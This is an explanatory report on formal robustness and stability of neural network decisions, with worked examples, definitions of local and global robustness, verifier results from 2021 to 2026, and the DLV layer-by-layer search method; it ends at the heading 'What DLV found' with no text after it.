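# Formal robustness and stability of neural network decisions across layers

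## What is a stable neural network decision?

A neural network is a function, fitted to example data, that turns a list of numbers (such as the pixels of a photograph or sensor readings) into an output, such as the label "stop sign" or a steering angle. Its decision for an input is stable, or robust, if no allowed change to the input alters the output by more than a stated amount. The allowed changes can also apply to values inside the network. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove such statements mathematically for every allowed change at once.

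Robustness is the most-studied property of neural networks, in part because it makes sense for almost any task. Programmers can often specify exactly what ordinary software should compute, and then prove that it does. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can do the same for recognising cats, because no one has a mathematical definition of a cat picture. But one can specify that a slightly brighter copy of a picture should get the same label as the original. This requirement is much weaker than correctness, since a network that labelled every picture "cat" would meet it.

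### Layers, activations and scores

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list to the next. A layer's activation is the list it outputs for a given input. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers.

Most layers first compute weighted sums of their inputs and add a constant to each sum, using weights and constants set by training. They then apply a simple non-linear function to each sum separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without non-linear functions, the whole network would compute only weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, however many layers it had.

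A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the decision is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision holds as long as the margin stays positive.

Other networks output a quantity instead of a class. A margin has no meaning for these, so stability depends on how much variation is considered acceptable. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) deals with networks that stand in for slower engineering models. It sets a lower and an upper limit around the output at the reference input, and calls the network locally stable if the output stays between them for every input in a surrounding region. For a steering network, the limits might be two degrees either side of the original angle.

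A very small classifier will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer with two values:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, begin a larger worked example with the same hidden layer. Here the output layer gives class A the score h1 + 1.25 and class B the score h2, so the margin of A over B is

m = h1 − h2 + 1.25.

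At the reference input (1, 0), both hidden values equal 1, the scores are 2.25 and 1, and m = 1.25. The network chooses class A, and we want to know how far the input can move before the decision changes to B.

### Adversarial examples

Stability became a pressing question when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would alter the label. They found a change that worked for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

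One of their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. A small network misread 2% of the test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised that only to 2.2%, while changes of about the same average size, found by a search, raised it to 100%. The search continued until the network misread each digit, so the finding is how small the changes were, rather than the 100% error rate. The altered digits also caused errors in a second network trained on entirely different images. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the second network misread 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

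Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect mainly to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and used that explanation to derive a fast way of producing adversarial inputs. Theoretical work continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 2013 observation. A network's behaviour under random noise is a poor guide to its behaviour under the worst change of the same size.

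### Distance and the perturbation region

"Small change" needs a measure. Suppose the change adds d1 to the first input number, d2 to the second, and so on up to dn. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list the distances in common use, of which three matter here:

| Distance | Formula | Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.01 | Changing one pixel by 0.28 |
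|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | largest of the \|di\| | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the di² | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| L1 | sum of the \|di\| | 7.84 | 0.28 |

The two changes in the table are the same size in L2 but very different sizes in L1 and L-infinity. A faint haze over the whole image is tiny in L-infinity and large in L1. A claim that a network is robust "to changes of size 0.1" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the distance.

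The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs over which the decision must hold. It usually contains every input within some radius of a reference input. Under L-infinity, each input number may move by up to the radius independently of the others, so the region is a box. In the running example, this is a square centred on (1, 0). Under L2 it would be a disc, and under L1 a diamond. Local robustness, the simplest of several competing formal definitions, requires the decision to stay the same throughout a region around one chosen input.

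Distances of this kind are a stand-in, sometimes a poor one, for whether two inputs mean the same thing. ISO/IEC (2023), an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, gives the example of a picture of a car that should keep its label under any rotation of up to five degrees. A person barely notices such a rotation, but it can greatly change the pixels along sharp edges, so a small L-infinity box around the original picture leaves out the rotated one. One can define the region by rotation angle instead, but only after identifying rotation as a change that should not affect the label.

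### Testing some points, proving all of them

In the running example with an L-infinity radius of 0.65, the decision for class A does not hold over the whole square. At (1, −0.65) the hidden values are 0.35 and 1.65, so m = 0.35 − 1.65 + 1.25 = −0.05, and the network chooses class B. The inputs that fail occupy roughly 1.5% of the square, in a thin strip along its lower edge. A tester who ran the network on 100 random points from the square would miss this strip, and see only class A, about one time in five.

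With only two inputs, a finer grid of test points would soon hit the strip, but images have too many inputs for this to work. Changing each pixel of an MNIST image by at most one grey level produces up to 3 to the power 784 different images, a number with 375 digits. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds.

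A proof covers all the points without visiting them. For the running example it needs one fact about ReLU: applying it to two numbers never moves them further apart. The two sums inside the hidden layer, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, differ by 2·x2. After ReLU they differ by at most 2·|x2|. So h1 − h2 can't be lower than −2·|x2|, and therefore

m ≥ 1.25 − 2·|x2|.

If the L-infinity change from (1, 0) is smaller than 0.625, then |x2| is smaller than 0.625 and m is positive, whatever the value of x1 and whether or not either ReLU outputs zero. At (1, −0.625) the margin is zero, and it is negative when x2 is slightly lower. The exact robustness radius of the example is therefore 0.625. The radius is the same in L2 and L1 because the nearest point of failure differs from the reference input in only one coordinate.

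Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this number the maximal safe radius. It is usually infeasible to compute for networks of realistic size, so methods instead provide a certified radius, the largest region size for which the method can prove robustness. On this example, a correct method may certify a radius well below 0.625, but never one above it.

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Given a network, a region and a property, it returns one of three answers: a certificate, which is a proof that the property holds at every point of the region; a counterexample, which is a point in the region where the property fails, such as (1, −0.65) for radius 0.65; or "unknown". A counterexample need not be an adversarial example, because Huang and colleagues reserve that term for inputs that a human would still classify as before, which a verifier cannot check.

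A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness requires a lot of computation, and much of the research on proof methods concerns what to give up in exchange for speed.

A verifier that reports a network as robust whenever a strong search finds no adversarial examples is not sound, because the search can miss examples that exist. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that such a verifier still counts as complete under a looser definition, which requires only that it answer "true" whenever the property is true. Authors define completeness differently, so a claim of completeness has to be read with its definition.

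Counterexamples are also easier to check than proofs. An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network once and looking at the output, but checking a proof requires following the reasoning or trusting the program that produced it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annual competition for verifiers accounts for this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that shows it, and the judges run the network on that input. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one false proof cancels fifteen correct answers. The large penalty is fair, since a false proof about a network used in an aircraft could be dangerous.

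### Three uses of the word "stability"

So far "stable" has described a decision that stays the same when the input changes, and the standards bodies use the word this way too. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard treats stability as the extent to which the output stays the same. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC (2025), calls for "invariant output under specified perturbations", which is closer to what a verifier can prove.

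Control engineers instead call a system stable if it stays near its target state after a disturbance or, in a stronger sense, returns to it. A car that returns to the middle of its lane after a gust pushes it sideways is stable in the stronger sense. This kind of stability is a property of a closed loop, in which each output of the controller changes its next input. For example, the steering angle moves the car, which changes the next camera image. Stable decisions do not guarantee a stable closed loop. If a network outputs "straight ahead" for every camera image, no perturbation can change its decisions, but a car it controls will leave the lane if it starts out pointing one degree to the left.

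In a third use of the term, a training procedure is stable if similar data, or a repeat run on the same data, gives a similar network. EASA, the European aviation regulator, sets separate objectives for this and for the stability of decisions in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The first covers the learning algorithm under disturbances such as labelling errors or a different random starting point, and the second covers the trained model under disturbances in operation, such as sensor noise.

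From here on, this report covers the stability of decisions and of controlled systems. Training stability is a separate field, but it affects how one should read published robustness figures. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then gave a leading verifier five minutes per image to prove local robustness on 100 test images, at an L-infinity radius of 0.007. It succeeded on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

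Ten networks of one design are a small sample, and the spread was wider at the chosen radius than at the other two tested on MNIST. Some of the spread may also come from differences in how hard the networks were to analyse in five minutes, since a proof attempt that ran out of time counted as a failure. Even so, networks with equal accuracy clearly differed in provable robustness. A certificate applies only to one set of trained weights, so a team that retrains its network has to prove everything again.

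## Which formal definitions of robustness are there, and which imply which?

Robustness can mean that the decision stays the same, that the output scores barely change, or that they change by no more than the input does. A network can meet one of these definitions and fail another at the same input, so a claim that 60% of images are "robust" means little unless it states which definition was used.

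### Four local definitions

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared four definitions that researchers were using, often without stating them, when they trained networks to be robust. Each definition takes an input x with true class y and sets a condition for every input x' within distance ε of x. Below, f(x) is the network's output, d measures distance between inputs, and D measures distance between outputs.

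| Definition | Condition for every x' with d(x', x) ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the highest score in f(x') is the score of y |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability of y at x' is greater than η |
| Standard robustness | D(f(x'), f(x)) ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | D(f(x'), f(x)) ≤ L · d(x', x) |

Classification robustness means that the network assigns the correct class to every input in the region. Its only parameter is ε, which makes it the easiest of the four definitions to interpret.

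Strong classification robustness needs probabilities, which most classifiers produce with a final step called softmax. Softmax replaces each score s with e^s and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The threshold η is usually just over one half. Researchers introduced this definition for training, which follows the slope of a numerical penalty. Training therefore needs a quantity that has a slope, such as a probability, rather than a condition that is either true or false, such as "the highest score belongs to y".

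Standard robustness limits how far the output can move, so it also applies to networks that don't choose a class. The two-degree limit on a steering angle is standard robustness with δ = 2. Lipschitz robustness limits the output change in proportion to the input change, so a tiny input change can cause only a tiny output change. The name comes from the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs.

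The running example illustrates all four definitions at the reference input (1, 0), where the margin is 1.25. The distance for both inputs and scores is L-infinity. Classification robustness holds for every ε below 0.625, the exact radius found earlier. Moving the input by some distance changes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 by at most twice that distance each, and ReLU does not magnify the change, so Lipschitz robustness holds with L = 2 and standard robustness holds with δ = 2ε. With two classes, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which exceeds 0.52 when the margin m exceeds about 0.08. Strong classification robustness with η = 0.52 therefore holds only for ε below about 0.585.

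### Implications and counterexamples

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. The output changes by at most L · d(x', x), and d(x', x) is at most ε, so the output changes by at most Lε.

The reverse fails. Consider a network with one input and the output

f(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1).

The output is 0 at x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 0.001 and stays there. It never differs from its value at x = 0 by more than 1, so standard robustness with δ = 1 holds at that point for every ε. But an input change of 0.001 changes the output by 1, so once ε is at least 0.001, Lipschitz robustness fails for every L below 1000. Replacing 1000 with a larger number makes the climb as steep as one likes. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness have no valid L at all. This is true of some functions, but every ReLU network of finite size has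 a finite Lipschitz constant, though it may be too large to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least one half, because no other class can have a higher probability when the true class has more than half. The implication fails with η = 0.35. If the true class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.45 and 0.15, the true class passes the threshold but the network predicts the second class. The converse fails with η = 0.52, since a true class with probability 0.40 is below the threshold but is still predicted if the other two have 0.35 and 0.25.

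Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other, as the running example shows. For ε = 0.6, the decision stays the same everywhere in the square, but the score of A rises by 1.2 at (1.6, 0.6), so standard robustness with δ = 1 fails. For ε = 0.65, no score changes by more than 1.3, so standard robustness with δ = 1.3 holds, but the decision changes at (1, −0.65).

Standard robustness does guarantee the decision when δ is less than half the margin at the reference input. If no score moves by more than δ, the winning score can drop by δ while a rival rises by δ, so the margin falls by at most 2δ. Huang and colleagues describe the same method in general terms. They use a Lipschitz constant to compute a range for every score, and the decision is robust if one class wins throughout those ranges. In the running example, δ = 2ε must be less than 0.625, so this method certifies only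 radii below 0.3125, half the true value. The certified radius is too small because the method combines the largest fall in one score with the largest rise in the other, and no single input produces both.

Which definition is better depends on how the output is used. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a blurred digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. A small change to the image that raises this to 91% satisfies classification robustness, while one that lowers it to 49% and changes the classification to 9 violates it. They consider this the wrong way round, because the probability hardly changed in the second case, and they advise against both classification definitions. Their argument is convincing if a later component uses the probabilities. But if a machine sorts letters by the digit alone, only the drop to 49% matters, because it sends a letter to the wrong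 town.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) distinguishes robustness for a given class from "arbitrary" classification robustness, which requires only that some single class wins throughout the region. A network that consistently misclassifies an image can meet the second condition but not the first with the true label as the given class. Huang and colleagues correctly explain in words that the winning class must be the same at every point, but their printed formula lets it vary, and every network satisfies that formula.

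### What networks satisfied in 2021

Casadio and colleagues tested the definitions on small networks trained to classify images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or German traffic signs (a ten-class selection). For each dataset, they trained one network for accuracy alone and three with an added penalty for violating strong classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness respectively. They ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per dataset, with ε = 0.1 in L-infinity, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which the property held.

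| Network trained for | Clothing: classification robustness | Clothing: standard robustness | Signs: classification robustness | Signs: standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

No network, including the two trained for Lipschitz robustness, satisfied that property for any image. Training for it still gave the best results on the other two properties. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train a network for a stronger property than the one to be proved.

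The chosen parameters partly explain this pattern. At distance 0.1, L = 10 allows the output to move by 1, while δ = 10 allows it to move by 10. The Lipschitz test was ten times stricter at the edge of the region, and stricter still closer in. The loose δ also explains how the clothing network could have standard robustness on every image but classification robustness on only 34%. If each score can move by 10, the decision is guaranteed not to change only where the margin exceeds 20.

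Strong classification robustness may have performed poorly only because of how the experiment was set up. Marabou could not handle softmax, so the tested networks limited their raw scores to between −100 and 100 instead of producing probabilities. A raw score above 0.52 does not prevent another class from scoring higher, so the implication proved above does not apply to these networks.

Random testing would have missed nearly all of this. Of the random points drawn from the perturbation regions, 100% met the standard condition and more than 98% met the strong classification condition.

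These percentages are out of date, since the networks had 30 hidden neurons and both training methods and verifiers have improved. The definitions are still in use. In 2024, Wurm adopted classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness to study how hard each is to check, and showed that questions about standard robustness and questions about classification robustness can be converted into each other with little computation.

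The conversion changes the network, so it does not contradict the counterexamples. To check standard robustness with a tool for classification robustness, one can add a final layer in which one class has a constant score of δ. Each original output gets two other classes, whose scores are the change in that output from its value at the original input and the negative of that change. The constant class wins or ties throughout the region exactly when no output moves by more than δ. A verifier built for one definition can therefore often be used for another. The same conditions can also be placed on the activations of a hidden layer.

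### From one input to all inputs

A local certificate covers only the surroundings of one input, so it gives no guarantee for a new image that the network receives in use. The obvious remedy is to require the same condition everywhere, so that the network must assign the same class to any two inputs x and x' with d(x', x) ≤ ε.

No useful classifier can meet this requirement, because only a network that gives every input the same class meets it. If a network gives class A to one input and class B to another, and all inputs on the straight line between them are allowed, we can divide that line into steps no longer than ε. At least one step must change the class, since otherwise both ends of the line would have the same class, and the two inputs at the ends of that step violate the requirement. This holds however small ε is. In the running example, (1, −0.62) gets class A and (1, −0.63) gets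 class B.

Standard and Lipschitz robustness do not have this problem, because scores can change gradually across a class boundary. In the running example, the bound L = 2 holds for every pair of inputs, not just those near (1, 0).

For classifiers, researchers have repaired the definition by excluding inputs on which the network has low confidence. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) define confidence as the highest softmax probability. They require that if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold κ, every x' within ε of x gets the same class as x. Inputs near a boundary can still change class, provided the network's confidence on them is no higher than κ.

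Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the margin and search for the smallest threshold at which the guarantee holds. In the running example, an L-infinity change of ε moves the margin by at most 2ε anywhere in the plane, so for ε = 0.1 every input with a margin above 0.2 keeps its class. A smaller threshold would not work, since at (1, −0.53) the margin is 0.19 and lowering x2 by 0.1 changes the decision. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of about 55%.

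Such a threshold is useful after deployment because an operator can check whether a new input is covered by running the network once and reading its confidence, with no further proof.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) weakens the condition further. It calls the 2024 version asymmetric, because only x has to be classified with confidence, and proposes a symmetric version that forbids a change of class only when the network is confident at both x and x'. Suppose the threshold is 80% and altering a few pixels changes the output from "dog" with 95% confidence to "cat" with 60%. This violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one.

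Asymmetric robustness implies symmetric robustness at the same threshold, because it forbids every change of class from a confident input, but the reverse is not true. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the symmetric condition holds from a margin of 0.1, or about 52.5% probability, because the margin would have to fall by more than 0.2 to pass from a confident A to a confident B. The asymmetric condition fails at that threshold. Symmetric robustness is enough if the system passes every low-confidence decision to a person, but not if a controller must act on every predicted class.

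Both versions can also hold trivially. A network that never reaches 90% confidence is globally robust at a 90% threshold. A proof at a high threshold is therefore useful only with evidence that realistic inputs reach that threshold.

### Why global proofs cost more

In a local proof the reference output is a known constant and only x' varies, but in a global proof x varies too, so the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. Computer scientists call a condition on pairs of runs a 2-safety property. The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues checks such a property by combining two copies of the network into one with twice as many inputs and neurons.

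A global proof takes more computation largely because it has more undecided ReLUs, neurons whose input can be either positive or negative within the region. For inputs within 0.3 of (1, 0), both sums in the running example stay positive, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and the network is simple to analyse. Over the whole plane, which a global proof must cover, both ReLUs are undecided. A global proof also uses two copies of the network, which raises the maximum number of "on" and "off" combinations for n undecided ReLUs from 2^n to 4^n.

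Treating the copies separately also loses information. Let both inputs of the running example lie between 0 and 1, and let the two runs differ by at most 0.1 in each input. In each run, h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) lies between 0 and 1, but these ranges only show that the two values of h2 differ by at most 1. Since x1 − x2 differs by at most 0.2 between the runs and ReLU cannot increase that difference, h2 also differs by at most 0.2. The newer methods gain most of their speed by tracking the difference between the runs from layer to layer.

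### Global results from 2024 to 2026

The first confidence-based proofs covered very small networks. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported proofs for networks of up to 50 neurons. One of these networks classified credit risk using a German data set. By testing successive confidence thresholds, they found in 45 seconds that it was globally robust at confidences of 75% and above, to the nearest 5 percentage points. Their verifier had to approximate softmax with straight-line pieces. This caused almost no error in the confidence with two classes, but up to about 0.17 with three, and the error grows with the number of classes.

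Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen applied their tool VHAGaR to networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest sufficient margin. It gets the lower bound by finding a high-margin input whose class an allowed change can alter, and the upper bound by proving that no such input has a margin above that bound. With three hours per problem, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which they had extended to the same task.

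The bounds are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce for the class. Every average upper bound that Marabou produced for the MNIST networks was above 100%, which gives no information because no input has a margin that high. Marabou's developers had concentrated on local robustness, so the comparison is better evidence of how badly a local tool can perform on global questions than of a weakness in Marabou.

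The threshold can be too high to be useful even when the gap is narrow. For an MNIST network with 100 neurons and L-infinity changes of up to 0.05, VHAGaR put the threshold at 57% to 58% of the largest possible margin. The most confidently classified digits in the data reached 73%, so the guarantee covers some real digits. For changes of up to 0.1, the threshold rose to at least 80%, which is higher than the margin of any digit in the data. Across all experiments, the proved threshold averaged about 0.9 times the highest margin found in the data. At that level, the guarantee covers only the most confidently classified images. The threshold is high partly because the definition covers every possible array of pixels, including noise, since nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images.

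Sampling is much faster but misleading here. Its lower bounds, computed from 70,000 images in the dataset, were on average about nine times weaker than VHAGaR's, so an engineer who relied on them would set the confidence threshold far too low.

The 2026 work of Athavale and colleagues tracks the difference between runs explicitly, in a tool called TwoSafe. It describes sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope starts from a central point and adds fixed directions, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the two runs start from

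x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b

x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term 0.45a keeps the runs together, and b and c let them drift apart by at most 0.1. These formulas cover exactly the pairs that the definition allows. A third zonotope follows the difference x − x' through the layers. The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours, among the thresholds tried.

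| Network's task | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

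The 2024 method succeeded only on the smallest of these networks. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

A network's size alone does not predict how hard it is to verify. The activity network has the most neurons, yet at ε = 0.001 its asymmetric proofs took under three seconds, while the tool failed on the particle network at lower thresholds. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. The aircraft result needs the most caution because its proofs cover only some of the possible flight situations. Among these, the researchers found no input on which the network was confident enough for the guarantee to apply, and there may be none.

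*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the global form of standard robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in a stated domain, to give outputs within δ of each other. This suits controllers, which should respond to similar situations with similar commands. The paper's tool, SABRE, first computes rough bounds on the difference between the network's runs on the two inputs. If these are too loose, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, according to which run gives that neuron the larger input. When the input is larger in the first run by some amount, the ReLU output is also larger in that run by between zero and that amount, which tightens the bounds. Some looseness remains after every split, so SABRE is sound but not complete.

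The method was tested on 817 problems with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. The rough bounds alone settled 115 problems and splitting settled another 204, which left about 60% unsolved. Splitting on single neurons in the usual way, without using the difference between runs to choose them, settled only 93 beyond the rough bounds, though it did better on one of the five benchmarks, a set of networks for small colour photographs.

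The 9,518 neurons are not directly comparable with VHAGaR's 2,077, because for the image networks the "global" domain was a box around one image in which each pixel could move by 2/256 to 12/256. The proofs compare every pair of nearby points inside that box, which is more than local robustness requires but far less than covering all images. Networks with proofs over a whole input space still had hundreds or low thousands of neurons.

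### Definitions in standards and regulation

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on formal methods, divides the subject differently, into four properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Stability, introduced earlier, is close to classification robustness when the network is a classifier. Sensitivity, like standard and Lipschitz robustness, concerns how much the output varies when the input does. Relevance concerns how strongly each input influences the output and has no counterpart among the four definitions above. Reachability concerns which situations a system can reach when a network acts in its environment over several steps. Huang and colleagues use "reachability" more narrowly, for the set of outputs that a network can produce from a given input region in a single run.

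EASA uses "robustness" to cover both the stability of a trained model under small, ordinary disturbances and its robustness in adverse conditions, such as rare cases at the edge of what the system should handle. A certificate that a decision doesn't change within a small box around an input is evidence of stability in EASA's sense. It doesn't show whether that decision is correct or how the model performs in adverse conditions, which can lie far outside any such box.

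## Can a decision be checked by searching one layer after another?

Robustness can be defined for the values inside a network as well as for its inputs. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016; improved version 2017) applies this idea in a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification). DLV tries a finite set of changes to one layer's activation and checks whether any of them alters the decision. If none does, it repeats the search in the next layer with finer changes.

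DLV stood out for the size of the networks it could handle. It ran on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, while a rival verifier that translated a whole network into logical constraints had reached about 300 ReLU neurons. But DLV's guarantee depends on conditions that nobody could establish for networks as large as VGG16, so a "safe" result for an image is not a certificate in the usual sense.

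### Safety at a hidden layer

For an input x, a region at layer k is a set of activations that includes the activation of x. The decision is safe for this region if the remaining layers map every activation in it to the same class as x. At the input layer, this is ordinary local robustness.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues assume that a human would give everything in the region the same class. The decomposition.al blog post *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* questions what this could mean beyond the input layer, since people can't look at a list of hidden values and judge what it shows. This is a good objection, because a hidden region matters only through the inputs that produce its activations. Any result about a hidden region therefore has to be related back to the input layer.

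Searching one layer after another works if the deeper region contains the activation of every point in the shallower region, which we can call the covering condition. If this condition holds and every activation in the deeper region leads to the class of x, then every point in the shallower region also has that class. So the shallower region is safe whenever the deeper one is.

In the running example, if each input moves by up to 0.3 from (1, 0), then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between 0.4 and 1.6, and so do the hidden values h1 and h2. The box in which h1 and h2 each range from 0.4 to 1.6 therefore meets the covering condition. In this box, the margin m is lowest at h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 1.6, where it equals 0.4 − 1.6 + 1.25 = 0.05. Because this is positive, the whole box is safe, which proves that the decision holds for all input changes up to 0.3.

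The converse is false, because a decision can be safe at the input layer while the hidden region is unsafe. For input changes of up to 0.6, the sums range from −0.2 to 2.2, and the hidden values from 0 to 2.2. The box for these values contains the point (0, 2.2), where m = −0.95 and the class is B. The decision is still safe at 0.6, because the exact radius is 0.625. No allowed input produces (0, 2.2), since the nearest input that does, (1.1, −1.1), is 1.1 away from the reference input. The box contains the point only because h1 and h2 vary independently in the box, although both depend on the same two inputs.

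A class change in a hidden region is only a candidate counterexample until the verifier finds an allowed input that produces it.

### Replacing the region with a finite search

A region usually contains infinitely many activations, so DLV visits only some of them. It moves from one to another by applying manipulations, which change one or more of the numbers in an activation. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted manipulations to represent things like scratches, bad camera angles or weather, but the ones DLV selects automatically just add or subtract a fixed step.

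A ladder is a sequence of activations produced by applying one manipulation after another, starting from the activation of x. It ends when the next step would leave the region. The search must follow every possible ladder, and the steps available at each activation must surround it so that the boxes they span cover the whole region. If the class never changes along any ladder, the region has zero variation, and the decision is "safe with respect to the manipulations".

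This is weaker than safety for the region, because the search checks only the points where the steps end. Suppose a step changes one number from 0 to 1, and the class is A at both ends but B around 0.5. The search would find only A. A manipulation is minimal if no finer manipulation leads to a point along the way whose class differs from those at both ends, so with minimal manipulations it is enough to check the ends.

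The paper has three theorems about these notions:

- **Theorem 1.** If the decision is safe for a region, it is safe with respect to any set of manipulations. This is immediate, since every point on a ladder lies in the region.
- **Theorem 2.** If the decision is safe with respect to a set of minimal manipulations, it is safe for the whole region.
- **Theorem 3.** If the manipulations at layer k refine those at layer k − 1, then safety with respect to the manipulations at layer k implies the same at layer k − 1.

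"Refine" means that each step at layer k − 1 can be reproduced by a chain of steps at layer k. Any ladder at layer k − 1 therefore corresponds to a longer ladder at layer k that passes through the same points and others in between. If the class never changes along the longer ladder, it doesn't change along the shorter one.

Theorem 3 alone gives a result only for a finite set of tested points in the input layer. Proving something about every input in the region requires minimal manipulations at some layer, so that Theorem 2 applies there. The covering condition then carries the result back to the input layer.

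### The algorithm

Starting from a layer that the user chooses, DLV repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a region.** In the starting layer, DLV selects the numbers that are furthest from the layer's average, up to a limit set by the user, and lets each vary by a fixed amount in both directions. In each later layer, it selects numbers that depend on those selected before, and widens their ranges until the covering condition holds.
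2. **Choose the manipulations.** Each selected number can go down by one step, stay the same or go up by one step. In later layers, DLV adjusts the step sizes so that the new manipulations refine the previous ones.
3. **Search for a class change.** If there is none along the ladders, DLV reports the layer as safe and goes on to the next layer.
4. **Map any class change back to the input.** If an input produces the activation, DLV reports that input as a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it discards the activation.

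DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 for much of this. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. In steps 1 and 2, DLV expresses the covering and refinement conditions as such formulas.

In steps 3 and 4, the solver works backwards through the layers to look for an input that produces a given activation. To produce the point (0, 2.2) in the running example, an input must satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 = 2.2. No x1 between 0.4 and 1.6 and x2 between −0.6 and 0.6 satisfy both, so DLV would discard the point. When an input exists, DLV runs the network on it to find the class. If several inputs produce the same activation, DLV can use any of them, because the later layers compute the same output for each.

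The search grows very quickly with how many numbers are selected. If 150 selected numbers can each take three values, there are 3 to the power 150 combinations, a number with 72 digits. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore split the selected numbers into small groups, called features, and assume that the features are independent. With groups of five, as in all their image experiments, there are 30 groups with 243 combinations each, or 7,290 in total.

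The running example shows how the independence assumption can fail. In the hidden box where h1 and h2 both range from 0.2 to 1.8, lowering h1 alone to 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.45, and so does raising h2 alone to 1.8. Doing both gives a margin of −0.35, so checking the two values separately would miss a class change in the box.

DLV can work through the features in one fixed order (single-path search) or try many orders (multi-path search). Multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs random trials and uses their results to decide what to try next. It is guaranteed to find the best order only if it runs forever.

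### What DLV found

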